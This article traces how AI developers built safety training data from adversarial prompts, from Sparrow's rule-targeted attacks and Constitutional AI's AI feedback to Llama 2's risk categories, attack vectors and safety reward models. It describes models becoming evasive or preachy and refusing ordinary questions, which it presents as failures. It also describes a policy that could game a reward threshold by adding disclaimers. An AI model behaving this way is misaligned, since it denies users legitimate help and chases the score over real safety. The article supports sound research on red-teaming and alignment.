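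Some of the disagreement came from errors, such as the moderation tool flagging refusals because they mentioned bombs. But Wan and colleagues also identify a difference in criteria, between whether the model did what it was asked and whether its reply could cause harm. In one case, Llama 3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. It complied, but the story was unlikely to mislead anyone. Their own labelling rule depended on the request. For weapons or hacking, giving steps was enough even if the steps would fail, while fake news had to be capable of doing harm. They treat these labels as a reference point rather than the truth, because one person made them and could not check every claim. They recommend that researchers state their criterion and test their evaluator against a small set of human labels.

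A reward model trained on comparisons has the same problem, even though it needs no cutoff between success and failure. Suppose one reply to a request for fake news is the pirate story, and the other is a refusal that explains in passing what makes false stories convincing. A crowdworker who judges harm by whether the model complied will pick the story as more harmful, while one who judges it by the likely consequences may pick the refusal. Anthropic's instructions allowed either choice, so the same reward model could have been trained on both kinds of label.

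## Late 2022: Attacks aimed at single rules, and AI labels on human-written attacks

Anthropic had let its crowdworkers decide both what to attack and what counted as harmful. In September 2022 DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, introduced a research chatbot called Sparrow, whose attackers had less freedom. DeepMind wrote a list of rules, gave each participant one, and asked them to trick Sparrow into breaking it and then say whether it had. DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) quotes rules such as "don't make threatening statements" and "don't make hateful or insulting comments". Others covered possibly harmful advice and claiming to be a person. DeepMind based the list on existing research into harmful language and expert advice.

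Asking people to break a specific rule can lead them to attacks they might not think of otherwise. Someone told to make a chatbot say harmful things will probably try insults or crime, while someone told to make it claim to be human might ask what it had for breakfast.

The rule also narrows the judgement. A participant who judges replies one at a time against a single rule can say that each of them broke it, which someone choosing between two replies cannot do.

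### A reward model that takes the rule as input

DeepMind used these judgements to train a rule-conditional reward model, which takes a conversation and the text of a rule and estimates whether Sparrow has broken that rule. The same conversation can therefore get different scores under different rules. If Sparrow politely explains how to hotwire a car, it breaks a rule against helping people commit crimes but not one against insults.

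A second reward model predicted which answers people would find useful. DeepMind trained it by showing participants several answers to the same question, some with evidence from a web search, and asking which they liked most. Both reward models then guided the reinforcement learning.

An invented example shows what the developer has to decide when combining two such scores. Suppose the total reward is the preference score minus a weight times the estimated probability that the reply breaks a rule. Hotwiring instructions have a preference score of 1.5 and a 90% chance of breaking a rule, while a polite refusal scores 0.4 and has a 2% chance.

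| Weight on the rule score | Reward for instructions | Reward for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| 3 | −1.20 | 0.34 |

With a weight of 1, policy optimisation would favour the instructions even though the rule model had identified the problem almost perfectly. The developer can fix this by changing the weight, without collecting new judgements. If annotators had weighed usefulness and safety together in one choice, changing the balance afterward would require relabelling the data.

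Participants talked to Sparrow both naturally and adversarially, and DeepMind kept adding their conversations to the training data, so the attacks and the reward models could keep up with Sparrow as it changed.

Participants could still trick Sparrow into breaking a rule 8% of the time after it was trained. According to DeepMind, its original dialogue model broke the rules roughly three times as often under the same kind of attack. Sparrow also had preference training and could search for evidence, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the large improvement came from the rule score.

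### Control over coverage, within the list

Assigning rules to annotators lets the developer control how many attacks target each rule. If 1% of freely chosen attacks concern a particular harm, 10,000 attacks will include about 100 on it. Split equally among 20 rules, the same 10,000 attacks would give each rule 500. The developer can also assign more people to a rule that the model keeps breaking. But assigning rules doesn't control which methods annotators use. All 500 attacks on a rule could use the same trick, so the counts would look balanced even if no one had tried an obvious role play.

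The 8% figure also counts only violations of the rules DeepMind had written. If Sparrow gave out somebody's home address and no rule covered personal information, the reply would not count as a failure. DeepMind called its rules preliminary and said a better set would need input from more experts and from affected groups. It had worked only in English and said further work was needed for other languages and cultures.

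Geoffrey Irving, one of Sparrow's developers, said in VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot* that the long-term goal was to have many more rules, probably arranged in a hierarchy with a few general rules at the top. An outside commentator objected that a rule written by a small group might be right in most cases but miss rare and sensitive ones. More detailed rules would help with known exceptions but do little about those nobody had thought of. They would also require more probing, since each new rule needs its own attacks.

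### Keeping the prompts and replacing the labels

In December, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) kept the adversarial prompts that crowdworkers had written but replaced human judgements of which reply was less harmful with those of a language model. The model followed a short list of written principles called a constitution.

Prompts can be reused with new labels because a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, for example, is still a useful test after the model and the instructions have changed. The original label records someone's choice between two particular replies, under the instructions they had at the time. Anthropic also had a practical reason to replace the labels. Its crowdworkers had often preferred evasive replies, such as a refusal with no explanation, and models trained on their choices learned to avoid difficult questions.

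The first stage starts with a model that Anthropic had trained to be helpful, without any harmlessness data. The model answers an adversarial prompt, often harmfully. The developers then ask it to criticise its answer according to one principle and rewrite it. They repeat this four times, each time drawing one of 16 principles at random. They then train a fresh pretrained model to imitate the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful answers so that it stays useful.

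When asked how to steal from a grocery store, the helpful model recommended going at a busy time and taking small items. Its first rewrite advised against theft and suggested food banks. The first rewrite usually produced most of the improvement. In the fourth round, the model criticized the discussion of illegality as possibly too intense for young children, although nothing in the prompt suggested a child was asking. This may be because one of the 16 principles concerns suitability for children. Bai and colleagues found that the criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the rewritten answers were generally less harmful. For large models, asking directly for a rewrite without the criticism worked about as well.

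In the second stage, the newly trained model generates two replies to each adversarial prompt. A separate language model, the feedback model, receives the conversation, both replies and one principle from a second set of 16, then selects the better reply in a multiple-choice question. Its choices become training data for a preference model, which then guides policy optimisation as usual. People still supply the helpfulness labels, in 135,296 comparisons.

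Crowdworkers had written 42,496 of the adversarial prompts. Anthropic generated the rest by showing a language model a few examples and having it write more.

| Use of the adversarial prompts | Written by people | Written by a model | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting answers | 42,496 | 140,335 | 23% |
| Comparing replies for harmlessness | 42,496 | 140,335 | 23% |
| Policy optimisation | 42,496 | 631,477 | 6% |

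The same human-written prompts were therefore used three times, and were also part of the human data that Anthropic extended with model-written prompts. By the last stage they made up only 6% of the prompts. It is hard to tell from the totals whether the other 94% added new kinds of attack or mostly repeated the old ones, and Bai and colleagues did not test how the results would change without the human-written prompts.

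### Training on probabilities

The feedback model produces more than a choice. It assigns a probability to each of the two options, and the developers use these probabilities as the training target. If p is the probability that the first reply is less harmful, and Δ is the first reply's score minus the second's, the loss for the pair becomes

loss = −p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ)

This loss is lowest when σ(Δ) = p. For a probability of 70%, the best score gap is 0.85, and a larger gap raises the loss. A label of "first reply" is equivalent to p = 1, where the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Bai and colleagues got much better results from training on the probabilities than from training on plain choices, and they attribute this to the probabilities being fairly accurate.

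They also tried having the feedback model reason step by step before answering. This made it better at identifying the preferable reply, but after arguing for one reply, it nearly always assigned that reply a probability close to 100%. Policies trained on these labels learned to give more extreme replies. The researchers fixed this by limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which kept the target gap between the two replies' scores at or below about 0.41. The preference model still learned which reply was better but was pushed less toward extreme scores.

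### Less evasive, and perhaps less harmful

Anthropic compared the new models with one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. All the models used the same prompts in reinforcement learning, so the prompts cannot explain the difference between them. However, the new models started from the version trained on rewritten answers, while the model trained on human labels started from a plain pretrained model.

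Crowdworkers wrote new conversations and chose between replies from two models at each turn. Anthropic calculated Elo scores, the ratings used in chess, from 8,135 comparisons for harmlessness and 10,274 for helpfulness. The models trained on AI labels scored significantly higher on harmlessness than the model trained on human labels, with little loss of helpfulness.

But Anthropic had changed the instructions. In its first large RLHF project, crowdworkers had judged these replies only by how harmful they were. Now, when both replies were equally harmless, they were to prefer one that explained its objection over an evasive one. The model trained on human labels had learned from choices made under the old instructions but was graded under the new ones. Its harmlessness score fell late in training, and Bai and colleagues suspect this was because it was becoming more evasive.

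The researchers also scored replies individually rather than against each other. They drew 256 replies to each of 64 adversarial prompts kept out of training, and used a trained model to predict how harmful a crowdworker would rate each reply, from 0 to 4. By this measure, training on either kind of label made the policy progressively less harmful. They caution that the ratings behind the measure may be inconsistent, since crowdworkers graded by their own standards.

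The evidence on evasiveness is clearer. When asked about the best career path for a woman, the older model, trained on human labels, replied, "Sorry, I'm unable to provide responses to this". The new one recommended a career that she was passionate about and listed several fields. When asked why prisons were full of Black and Brown people, the older model again declined, while the new one discussed racial bias in the justice system. After reading a larger set of samples, the researchers judged the new model similarly harmless but much less evasive. That seems a safer conclusion than one based on the Elo scores alone.

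Training on AI labels also led to over-optimisation. With too much training, the policy became overly harsh, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to adversarial prompts. Anthropic rewrote some principles to discourage preachy or accusatory replies, which seemed to help. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that developers can make such changes quickly by rewriting a principle and relabelling the data, whereas crowdworkers would have to learn the new policy and annotate many replies again.

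These results don't establish robustness to new kinds of attack, because the crowdworkers' test conversations, though new, resembled those used in training. Bai and colleagues listed robustness as an unsolved problem and hoped a less evasive model would make it practical to train on far more automated attacks.

### Missing principles and shared blind spots

General principles can cover harms that nobody listed. In the wifi example, the instruction asked the model to point out anything "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal", and the model objected that hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy. None of the 32 principles contains the word "privacy". The model made the connection itself, so this works only when it understands the harm.

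Several principles mention racism or sexism, while none mentions medical advice or self-harm. Training on a human-written prompt about a dangerous diet could therefore have little effect on the policy if the feedback model found nothing wrong with the advice. *Reflect* (2026), which describes a later method for applying written principles, acknowledges that it too may struggle with ethical concerns that its constitution doesn't state well. Adding a principle is easy, but someone first has to notice that it is missing, and fewer people read the replies when there are fewer human judges. Bai and colleagues warned that their method made it easier to deploy models that people had not thoroughly tested and observed.

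A feedback model can also have the right principle but lack the knowledge to apply it. Suppose neither the policy nor the feedback model has learned that two cleaning products give off a poisonous gas when mixed. The policy recommends the mixture, and the feedback model prefers that reply because it is detailed and friendly. Drawing a different principle won't help, because the same model still interprets it. Some crowdworkers might not know about the gas either, but others probably would. Human mistakes vary from person to person, whereas one model can repeat the same mistake across thousands of labels, and the policy can then learn it.

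Anthropic's own tests of AI judgement could not rule this out. On 438 comparisons covering helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, larger models performed nearly as well as preference models trained on human feedback, and the trend suggested that still larger ones would match them. In another test, models had to distinguish harmful from ethical behaviour in 254 conversations. The researchers included only conversations that the attacker and an independent reviewer had rated at the same end of the scale, which left out the disputed cases where a judge is most likely to be wrong.

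Later work suggests that an AI judge's agreement with people on ordinary text is a poor predictor of its performance under attack. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) cites one study in which GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, and another in which AI judges of harmfulness performed close to chance on the unfamiliar text that red teaming produces. AI judges also tend to favour longer answers and their own writing.

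A larger judge may not be enough. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) studied policies trained against judges that had no correct answer to consult, and found that the judges shared a weakness when checking an answer was harder than producing a plausible one. Using larger or more varied judges didn't remove it, but making the judge commit to its own answer before using the policy's helped. The study's questions did have correct answers, so these results apply most directly to factual dangers like the cleaning products. For a request with no single correct reply, a judge might instead have to list the dangers in the prompt before reading either response, though it would still miss any danger it didn't know about.

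## 2023: Llama 2 annotators pick the safest reply, and a safety reward model learns from them

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, along with a long account of how it had trained the chat version. Anthropic had recently used a language model to judge harmlessness, but Meta still had people both write the adversarial prompts and judge the replies. It gave them much more detailed instructions than Anthropic's crowdworkers had received.

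Touvron and colleagues asked annotators to build each adversarial prompt from a risk category, the kind of harm it aims at, and an attack vector, the style of the request. They used three broad risk categories:

- illicit and criminal activities, such as terrorism, theft and human trafficking
- hateful and harmful activities, such as defamation, self-harm, eating disorders and discrimination
- unqualified advice, such as medical, financial or legal advice

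The attack vectors were more varied.

| Attack vector | Example |
|---|---|
| Psychological manipulation | Appealing to authority |
| Logic manipulation | A false premise |
| Syntactic manipulation | Misspelling |
| Semantic manipulation | Metaphor |
| Perspective manipulation | Role play |
| Non-English languages | – |
| Others | – |

DeepMind's rules specified what Sparrow's attackers should target but not how. Meta's scheme covers both, with three risk categories and six named attack vectors, so a developer can spot untested combinations, such as misspelled requests for financial advice. Touvron and colleagues don't report how many prompts fall into each of the 18 combinations, so it is hard to know how evenly the annotators covered them.

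The guidelines also described a good reply, which should first deal with any immediate danger, then explain the risks of what the user is asking about, and finally give further information if possible. A bare refusal does only part of this. Meta revised the guidelines as it found new risks.

Annotators had to pass four tests before working on the project. One had 42 questions on sensitive topics, ranking and writing, and candidates had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers. Another had 31 questions in which candidates graded and ranked replies, and they had to match the preferences of Meta's team on more than 26. These tests should make the annotators' choices more consistent than those of crowdworkers who each decide what "harmful" means. They also select people who see harm much as Meta's team does, and a candidate who recognised a danger the team had missed would have lost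 marks.

### One annotation, step by step

Suppose an annotator writes a prompt that asks for unqualified medical advice and relies on a false premise: "My chest has felt tight since this morning. Chest tightness is always stress, so which breathing exercise will fix it fastest?"

She then sees two replies. To make them differ, Meta samples them from two variants of the model at different temperatures (temperature controls how random the wording is). The first reply lists three breathing exercises. The second tells her to call an ambulance, explains that a tight chest can mean a heart attack, and adds that she can breathe slowly while she waits.

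The annotator picks the second reply as safer. Anthropic had asked its annotators to pick the more harmful reply, so its adversarial conversations got worse as they went on, as Bai and colleagues point out. She then grades her preference as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/unsure", the last of which is close to a tie, though she can't declare one. Finally, she labels which replies are safe, and marks only the second.

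Touvron and colleagues had annotators compare two replies at a time, rather than rank several as OpenAI's annotators had, mainly to collect more varied prompts.

The safety labels divide Meta's pairs into three groups.

| Safety labels | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Chosen reply safe, other reply unsafe | 18% |
| Both replies safe | 47% |
| Both replies unsafe | 35% |

These shares imply that about 44% of the replies were unsafe, so the annotators were good at finding prompts that the models handled badly. But fewer than one in five pairs contained one safe reply and one unsafe reply.

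A reward model can learn from a pair of replies even when both are unsafe. If the annotator had been choosing between the list of breathing exercises and a second list that ended with advice to see a doctor if the tightness lasted a week, she would probably have picked the second. From many such pairs, a reward model can learn that mentioning a doctor is better than not mentioning one, or that a burglary guide with its last step missing is better than a complete one. It can't learn that waiting a week is dangerous, because neither reply advises getting help sooner. It also can't learn that both replies are unacceptable, because the ranking loss depends only on the gap between their scores. If a certain kind of prompt appeared only in pairs like this, the reward model would never be trained on a safe reply to it.

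Comparisons between two safe replies can reward a model for following the rest of the guidelines and not just for refusing. For example, an annotator might prefer advice to call an ambulance over a curt statement that the model can't discuss health.

There is no fourth group because Meta left out pairs in which the annotator chose an unsafe reply over a safe one. Touvron and colleagues explain that they expected people to prefer safer replies. Annotators were supposed to choose the safest reply, so one who chose the unsafe reply may have clicked the wrong button or judged by helpfulness instead. Training on such a pair would raise the unsafe reply's score relative to the safe reply's.

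Some of the excluded pairs may have contained sound choices. For example, an annotator may have been too quick to label a useful answer about kitchen knives "unsafe", and then sensibly preferred it to a refusal. Meta's rule discards the annotator's choice in such cases, although the label could equally have been wrong. Touvron and colleagues don't report how many pairs they excluded.

### Why safety got its own reward model

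Meta collected helpfulness comparisons separately, under different guidelines, and trained a second reward model on them. A reply can be helpful but unsafe, and Touvron and colleagues give the example of detailed instructions for making a bomb. A single reward model would have to learn which reply is better and also whether the prompt is adversarial, because the right choice between an answer and a refusal depends on the prompt. They thought two models would each have an easier task.

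Two of their examples show how far the models can disagree. The scores run from 0 to 1.

| Prompt and reply | Safety score | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| How do Ponzi schemes work, and how do people set them up? The reply explains both. | 0.21 | 0.98 |
| How can I cheat customers by selling them cars that don't run? The reply refuses. | 0.95 | 0.20 |

The two scores average 0.60 for the first reply and 0.58 for the second, so a single averaged score would be nearly the same for a useful but possibly risky reply and a safe one of little use. As with Sparrow, separate scores let the developer decide later how to combine them. The first example also suggests that the safety model can be too strict, because the reply describes a well-known fraud in about as much detail as an encyclopedia would and ends by warning that it is illegal.

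Touvron and colleagues don't report training a single reward model on the same data for comparison, so the best evidence comes from other papers. In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers ranked the same replies once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, so they didn't have to weigh one against the other. *BeaverTails* (2023) reports that a policy trained on a single combined preference did worse than one trained on separate preferences, probably because the combined question was ambiguous for annotators. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) found that separate preferences improved both helpfulness and harmlessness.

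These experiments give stronger evidence for asking annotators two questions than for training two reward models. The policies trained on separate preferences also used a different optimisation method, which raises helpfulness while keeping harm below a limit, so the improvement can't be attributed to the separate reward models alone.

Not all later developers have followed Meta in training separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a single reward model "covering different capabilities". *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) lists another, InternLM2-7B-Reward, whose developers used more than 2.4 million pairs and explicitly balanced helpfulness with harmlessness. But *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) still fits separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness to evaluate its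 results.

### The data, and how Meta kept it current

Meta trained the safety reward model on a mixture of 90% safety data and 10% helpfulness data. The safety data included all of Meta's own safety comparisons and the 43,966 harmlessness comparisons published by Anthropic. The helpfulness data came from Meta and from public collections. Touvron and colleagues found that this 10% was especially useful for pairs where both replies were safe. This makes sense, because an annotator choosing between two safe replies is mostly judging which answer is better.

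Anthropic's crowdworkers contributed to the safety training of another company's model, although their choices had favored evasive replies and Meta asked for explanations in its guidelines. Touvron and colleagues saw no harm to their reward models from adding public preference data, and hoped the extra variety would make the models harder to exploit. They don't say whether they tested for evasiveness.

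Both reward models started from versions of the chat model. Touvron and colleagues wanted them to have the same knowledge as the chat model, since otherwise they might reward it for making things up. But the reward models probably also share the chat model's gaps. If the chat model has never learned that a tight chest can be an emergency, the reward models start without that knowledge too, and only the annotators' choices can correct this.

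Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons, covering both helpfulness and safety, in 14 weekly batches. The first batch had 5,561 comparisons and the last had 249,356. Nathan Lambert's blog post *Llama 2: an incredible open LLM* (2023) gives two rough estimates of what they would have cost in total at market rates, more than $8 million and about $25 million. Even the lower estimate is far more than Anthropic had paid its crowdworkers.

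Meta collected comparisons weekly, and before each new round of tuning it gathered them on replies from its latest models. This kept the reward model's training data close to the policy's current output. Redwood had similarly had its contractors attack each new version of its filter.

As the models improved, the comparisons got harder, and annotators marked many more pairs "negligibly better/unsure" and far fewer "significantly better". Later batches were larger, but the reward model probably learned less from a typical pair in them.

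### Adding a margin to the loss

The ordinary ranking loss treats all choices alike, whether the annotator was certain or nearly guessing. Meta used the four grades to add a margin, m:

loss = −log σ(score of chosen reply − score of rejected reply − m)

The margin grows with the strength of the annotator's preference. Touvron and colleagues tried a set of small margins and a set of large ones. Suppose the reward model scores the advice to call an ambulance one point above the breathing exercises. Without a margin, the loss is 0.31 whatever the annotator's grade, but adding one makes the loss depend on the grade.

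| Annotator's grade | Small margin | Loss | Large margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 0.69 | 3 | 2.13 |
| Better | 2/3 | 0.54 | 2 | 1.31 |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 0.41 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Negligibly better/unsure | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.31 |

If the annotator called the ambulance reply significantly better, the large margin makes the loss high for a one-point lead, and the reward model would need a four-point lead to bring it back down to 0.31. If she was unsure, a one-point lead still gives a loss of 0.31.

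The published test of the margin covers only the helpfulness reward model. Overall accuracy was 62.5% without a margin, 63.0% with the small one and 62.9% with the large one. On "significantly better" pairs, accuracy rose from 79.1% without a margin to 80.4% with the small one and 80.7% with the large one. The large margin slightly reduced accuracy on near-ties, from 54.5% to 54.3%. It also pushed scores toward the extremes, which Touvron and colleagues thought might be a problem for PPO, since PPO can be sensitive to how rewards are distributed.

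These are small gains, and Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing the improvements shrink as the data grew. However, *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) finds that a well-chosen margin improves both the reward model and the policy. It proposes setting the margin from the reward model's own confidence, so annotators wouldn't have to grade their preferences. Neither result is specific to safety.

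### Teaching the model where "unsafe" begins

Meta used the safety labels to add a second loss, which trained the safety reward model to distinguish safe replies from unsafe ones as well as rank them. Touvron and colleagues measured recall, the share of unsafe replies that score below 0.5.

| Measure on Meta's safety test set | Ranking loss only | With safety loss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, chosen reply safe and other unsafe | 93.0% | 94.3% |
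| Accuracy, both replies safe | 56.0% | 56.9% |
| Accuracy, both replies unsafe | 59.5% | 59.9% |
| Accuracy, all pairs | 63.7% | 64.5% |
| Recall of unsafe replies | 73.0% | 90.4% |

Adding the second loss barely changed accuracy, but it cut the share of unsafe replies that the model missed from 27% to under 10%. The comparison doesn't report how many safe replies the model also scored below 0.5.

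Meta didn't publish the formula for its safety loss, but Dai and colleagues published one with the same purpose. Their model outputs a cost, C, which should be above zero for a harmful reply and below zero for a harmless one. With s = +1 for a reply labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless, the loss for a pair is

loss = −log σ(C₁ − C₂) − log σ(s₁C₁) − log σ(s₂C₂)

where reply 1 is the more harmful of the two. The first term ranks the replies, and the other two put each reply on the correct side of zero.

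Suppose the model gives the worse of the two unsafe lists of breathing exercises a cost of −1 and the other −3. The order is right, so the ranking term is only 0.13. But both costs are on the harmless side of zero, while the labels mark both replies as unsafe, so the other two terms add 1.31 and 3.05. If training raises both costs by five points, to 4 and 2, the total loss drops from 4.49 to 0.27. The ranking term stays at 0.13 because it depends only on the difference between the costs, so the comparison alone could not teach the model that both replies are unsafe.

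Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that this correction can fail. When an annotator ranks two harmless replies, the ranking term pushes the less safe one toward the harmful side. A prompt with k replies has k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k labels, so five replies give ten comparisons and five labels. They construct an example in which the comparisons outweigh the labels. This is much less of a worry for Meta's data, where each prompt has two replies, which give one comparison and two labels.

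Pandit and colleagues also found that Dai and colleagues' cost model reacted to alarming words, a problem that may apply more widely. One prompt asked how a character in a book could realistically pick a lock, and the reply said that this was impossible without a lockpick and suggested calling a locksmith. The cost model scored this harmless reply as clearly unsafe. Pandit and colleagues chose their examples to show the advantages of their own model, but words like "lockpick" appear often in unsafe replies, and a safety reward model trained on adversarial prompts could easily learn to rely on them.

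They would drop the comparisons and train a classifier on safe and unsafe labels. *BeaverTails* had tested a similar idea and found that a cost model trained on rankings led to better safety tuning than a classifier. One possible reason is that a classifier isn't trained to score one safe reply above another, so the policy gets no extra reward for explaining a danger when a curt refusal already counts as safe.

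### What 64.5% accuracy means

For each batch, Meta set aside 1,000 comparisons for testing. A reward model is accurate on a pair if it gives the higher score to the reply the annotator chose, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Touvron and colleagues compared the two reward models on the safety test set at each grade of preference.

| Annotator's grade | Safety model | Helpfulness model |
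|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3% | 89.9% |
| Better | 76.3% | 73.2% |
| Slightly better | 65.7% | 63.8% |
| Negligibly better/unsure | 55.3% | 54.5% |
| All pairs | 64.5% | 62.8% |

Much of the test consists of pairs on which no model could do well, which may help explain why a separate model and a large collection of adversarial prompts produced an overall lead of only 1.7 points. When annotators say they are unsure, another annotator might well have chosen the other reply. Touvron and colleagues confirm that people agreed more on clearly different replies, and they consider accuracy on those pairs the most important for improving the policy. For Llama 3, Meta filtered out pairs with similar replies before training the reward model.

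Overall accuracy depends little on the clearest cases, which are pairs with one safe and one unsafe reply. If the test set has the same mix as the whole data set, these pairs make up 18% of it. That assumption seems reasonable, because weighting each group's accuracy by its share gives 64.7%, very close to the reported 64.5%. A perfect score on these pairs would raise overall accuracy by only about one point. The other 82% of pairs mostly test whether the model can predict which of two safe replies, or which of two unsafe ones, an annotator preferred.

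When annotators had marked one reply "significantly better", the safety model scored the other reply higher 5.7% of the time, compared with 10.1% for the helpfulness model. These errors matter most in policy optimisation, where rewarding a clearly dangerous reply does far more damage than confusing two similar ones.

The comparison also understates the value of safety data, because the helpfulness model was trained on some of it. Half of that model's training data was Meta's helpfulness comparisons, and the other half came from Meta's safety comparisons and public collections. A helpfulness model trained without any adversarial prompts might have done much worse on this test, but Touvron and colleagues don't report results for one.

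GPT-4 scored 58.1% on the same test set, but Meta only asked it to "choose the best answer between A and B", without mentioning safety or providing the guidelines. The score is therefore weak evidence that human labels were still worth paying for, and a poor guide to how well an AI judge with written principles, like Anthropic's, would have done.

The safety model's results on Meta's helpfulness comparisons are the better argument for using two models. Its overall accuracy was only 56.2%, compared with 63.2% for the helpfulness model, and on "significantly better" pairs it was 64.6%, compared with 80.7%. Training a policy on the safety score alone would often push it toward the less useful answer to an ordinary question, even when a person could easily see the difference.

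## 2023: What happened when Llama 2 reused the prompts in policy optimisation

Meta now had two reward models that could disagree sharply, but policy optimisation needs a single reward for each reply. Instead of adding the two scores with weights, Touvron and colleagues wrote a rule that uses one score and ignores the other. The reward for a reply is

- its safety score, if Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to draw an unsafe reply, or if the safety score is below 0.15
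- its helpfulness score in every other case

Both scores run from 0 to 1. Meta applied the inverse of the sigmoid function to the selected score, which turns 0.5 into 0, 0.9 into about 2.2 and 0.1 into about −2.2. It then whitened the results, which usually means rescaling them to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This made training more stable and kept the reward in proportion to the KL penalty, whose coefficient was 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones.

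Three invented cases show how the rule works. In each, the reply is unsafe but detailed and friendly, and the helpfulness model scores it 0.90.

| Prompt | Tagged? | Safety score | Score used | Reward before whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write me a fake sick note from a hospital | Yes | 0.30 | Safety | −0.85 |
| How do I get rid of a wasps' nest? | No | 0.10 | Safety | −2.20 |
| How can I lose weight before my wedding? | No | 0.20 | Helpfulness | +2.20 |

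The first reply supplies the note. Its safety score is above 0.15, but the prompt is tagged, so the safety score is still used as the reward, and a refusal scoring 0.95 would receive a much higher one. The second reply recommends petrol and a match. Nobody had marked the question as risky, but the reply's safety score is below 0.15, so that score is used as the reward. The third reply sets out a starvation diet. Its safety score is low but not below 0.15, so its high helpfulness score is used instead, and training makes similar replies more common. A sensible diet plan with a helpfulness score of 0.80 would receive a lower reward.

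The third case would be common without tags. On Meta's safety test set, the 0.15 threshold had a recall of 0.55, so 45 of every 100 unsafe replies scored too high to trigger it. Those 45 would have been rewarded for helpfulness if their prompts were untagged, whereas every reply to a tagged prompt gets its safety score. Annotators who write a prompt to draw an unsafe reply already know it is risky, so tagging these prompts presumably took Meta little extra work. The threshold is a backup for prompts whose danger nobody foresaw. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) later used a similar division, with a safety reward for harmful prompts and a separate helpfulness reward for harmless ones.

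A higher threshold would catch more unsafe replies, and at 0.5 the safety model's recall was 90.4%. But that threshold would also have penalised the fairly harmless explanation of Ponzi schemes, which scored only 0.21, even if the prompt was untagged. At 0.15 the precision was 0.89, so about one in nine of the replies below the threshold was safe. That proportion is probably higher on ordinary prompts, because unsafe replies to them are rare.

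The rule also makes the reward jump suddenly. If a small disclaimer raised the diet plan's safety score from 0.14 to 0.16, its reward before whitening would go from −1.82 to +2.20. A policy could therefore gain a lot on untagged prompts by making an unsafe reply look slightly safer. Touvron and colleagues don't report whether this happened.

### Where the prompts came back

Meta began training Llama 2 on adversarial prompts before RLHF. Annotators wrote some of these prompts together with a safe reply for the model to imitate. Meta stopped collecting these examples after a few thousand because the model was soon writing safe replies that were often more detailed than the average annotator's. From then on, Meta relied on annotators' comparisons of model replies, and reused the prompts from those comparisons in RLHF.

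The prompts were first reused in rejection sampling, which kept the replies that the best available reward model scored highest. Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated replies, and the smaller models were trained to imitate the selected ones. A small model could therefore learn from safe replies that it would hardly ever have produced itself.

Up to the third RLHF version, Meta trained each version only on replies from the one before. The third version was worse at some things, such as rhyming, so Meta trained later versions on the best replies from all earlier ones.

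Meta used rejection sampling alone for the first four RLHF versions, then ran PPO on top of it. Each PPO run had 200 to 400 iterations with 512 replies in each, or roughly 100,000 to 200,000 replies. Touvron and colleagues don't report what share of these were replies to adversarial prompts.

Meta also used the prompts for context distillation. It added a sentence such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before an adversarial prompt, which led the model to write a safer reply. It then trained the model on the prompt and the safer reply, leaving out the added sentence.

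Annotators had labelled their prompts by risk category, and Meta used these labels to write more specific instructions. For false information, Meta instructed the model to refute the claim, give evidence against it and suggest other sources. These specific instructions raised safety scores more than the general ones.

The instructions sometimes made good replies worse. One user asked whether the Republican Party's symbol is an elephant "because they're fat and lazy". Without the instruction, the model said no and described the Thomas Nast cartoon that introduced the symbol, but with it, the model lectured on stereotypes and never explained the elephant. Meta therefore kept a distilled reply only if its safety score was higher than the original's. This prevented many bad replacements, since a good reply usually had a high score already. But the check used only the safety score, and a vague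 lecture can score well on safety, so it may still have replaced some useful replies.

### With and without adversarial prompts

The most direct evidence on reuse comes from two intermediate versions of the chat model, one trained with adversarial prompts in its RLHF stage and one without. Touvron and colleagues collected both versions' replies to held-out test prompts and scored them with the two reward models.

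The version trained with adversarial prompts scored higher on the safety test, and its long tail of scores near zero was thinner. One cluster of replies moved from very low scores to very high ones. Scores on the helpfulness test did not visibly fall. The thinner tail is the more important result because safety is a long-tail problem.

The safety reward model's scores are weak evidence of this improvement, because RLHF trains the policy to raise them. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that this training almost always succeeds, so the scores would probably have risen somewhat even if the replies had not become safer.

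Meta also checked its reward models in other ways. Three annotators rated a set of replies on a seven-point scale, and replies with higher ratings had higher average reward scores. Scores from a more general reward model, trained on public data, showed no sign that Meta's reward scores were drifting away from human preferences. Touvron and colleagues thought that collecting new comparisons for each version might have helped prevent this. GPT-4 rated the final Llama 2 chat model above ChatGPT more than 60% of the time, a smaller margin than Meta's own reward models gave. These checks make it likely that at least some of the improvement was real, but none of them had people compare the two versions in this test.

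The evaluation was also limited because the test prompts came from the same weekly annotation batches as the training prompts. Annotators wrote both sets under the same guidelines, with the same risk categories and attack vectors. High scores on held-out prompts show that the model had learned more than replies to particular questions, but they don't show that it could resist a style of attack missing from the guidelines.

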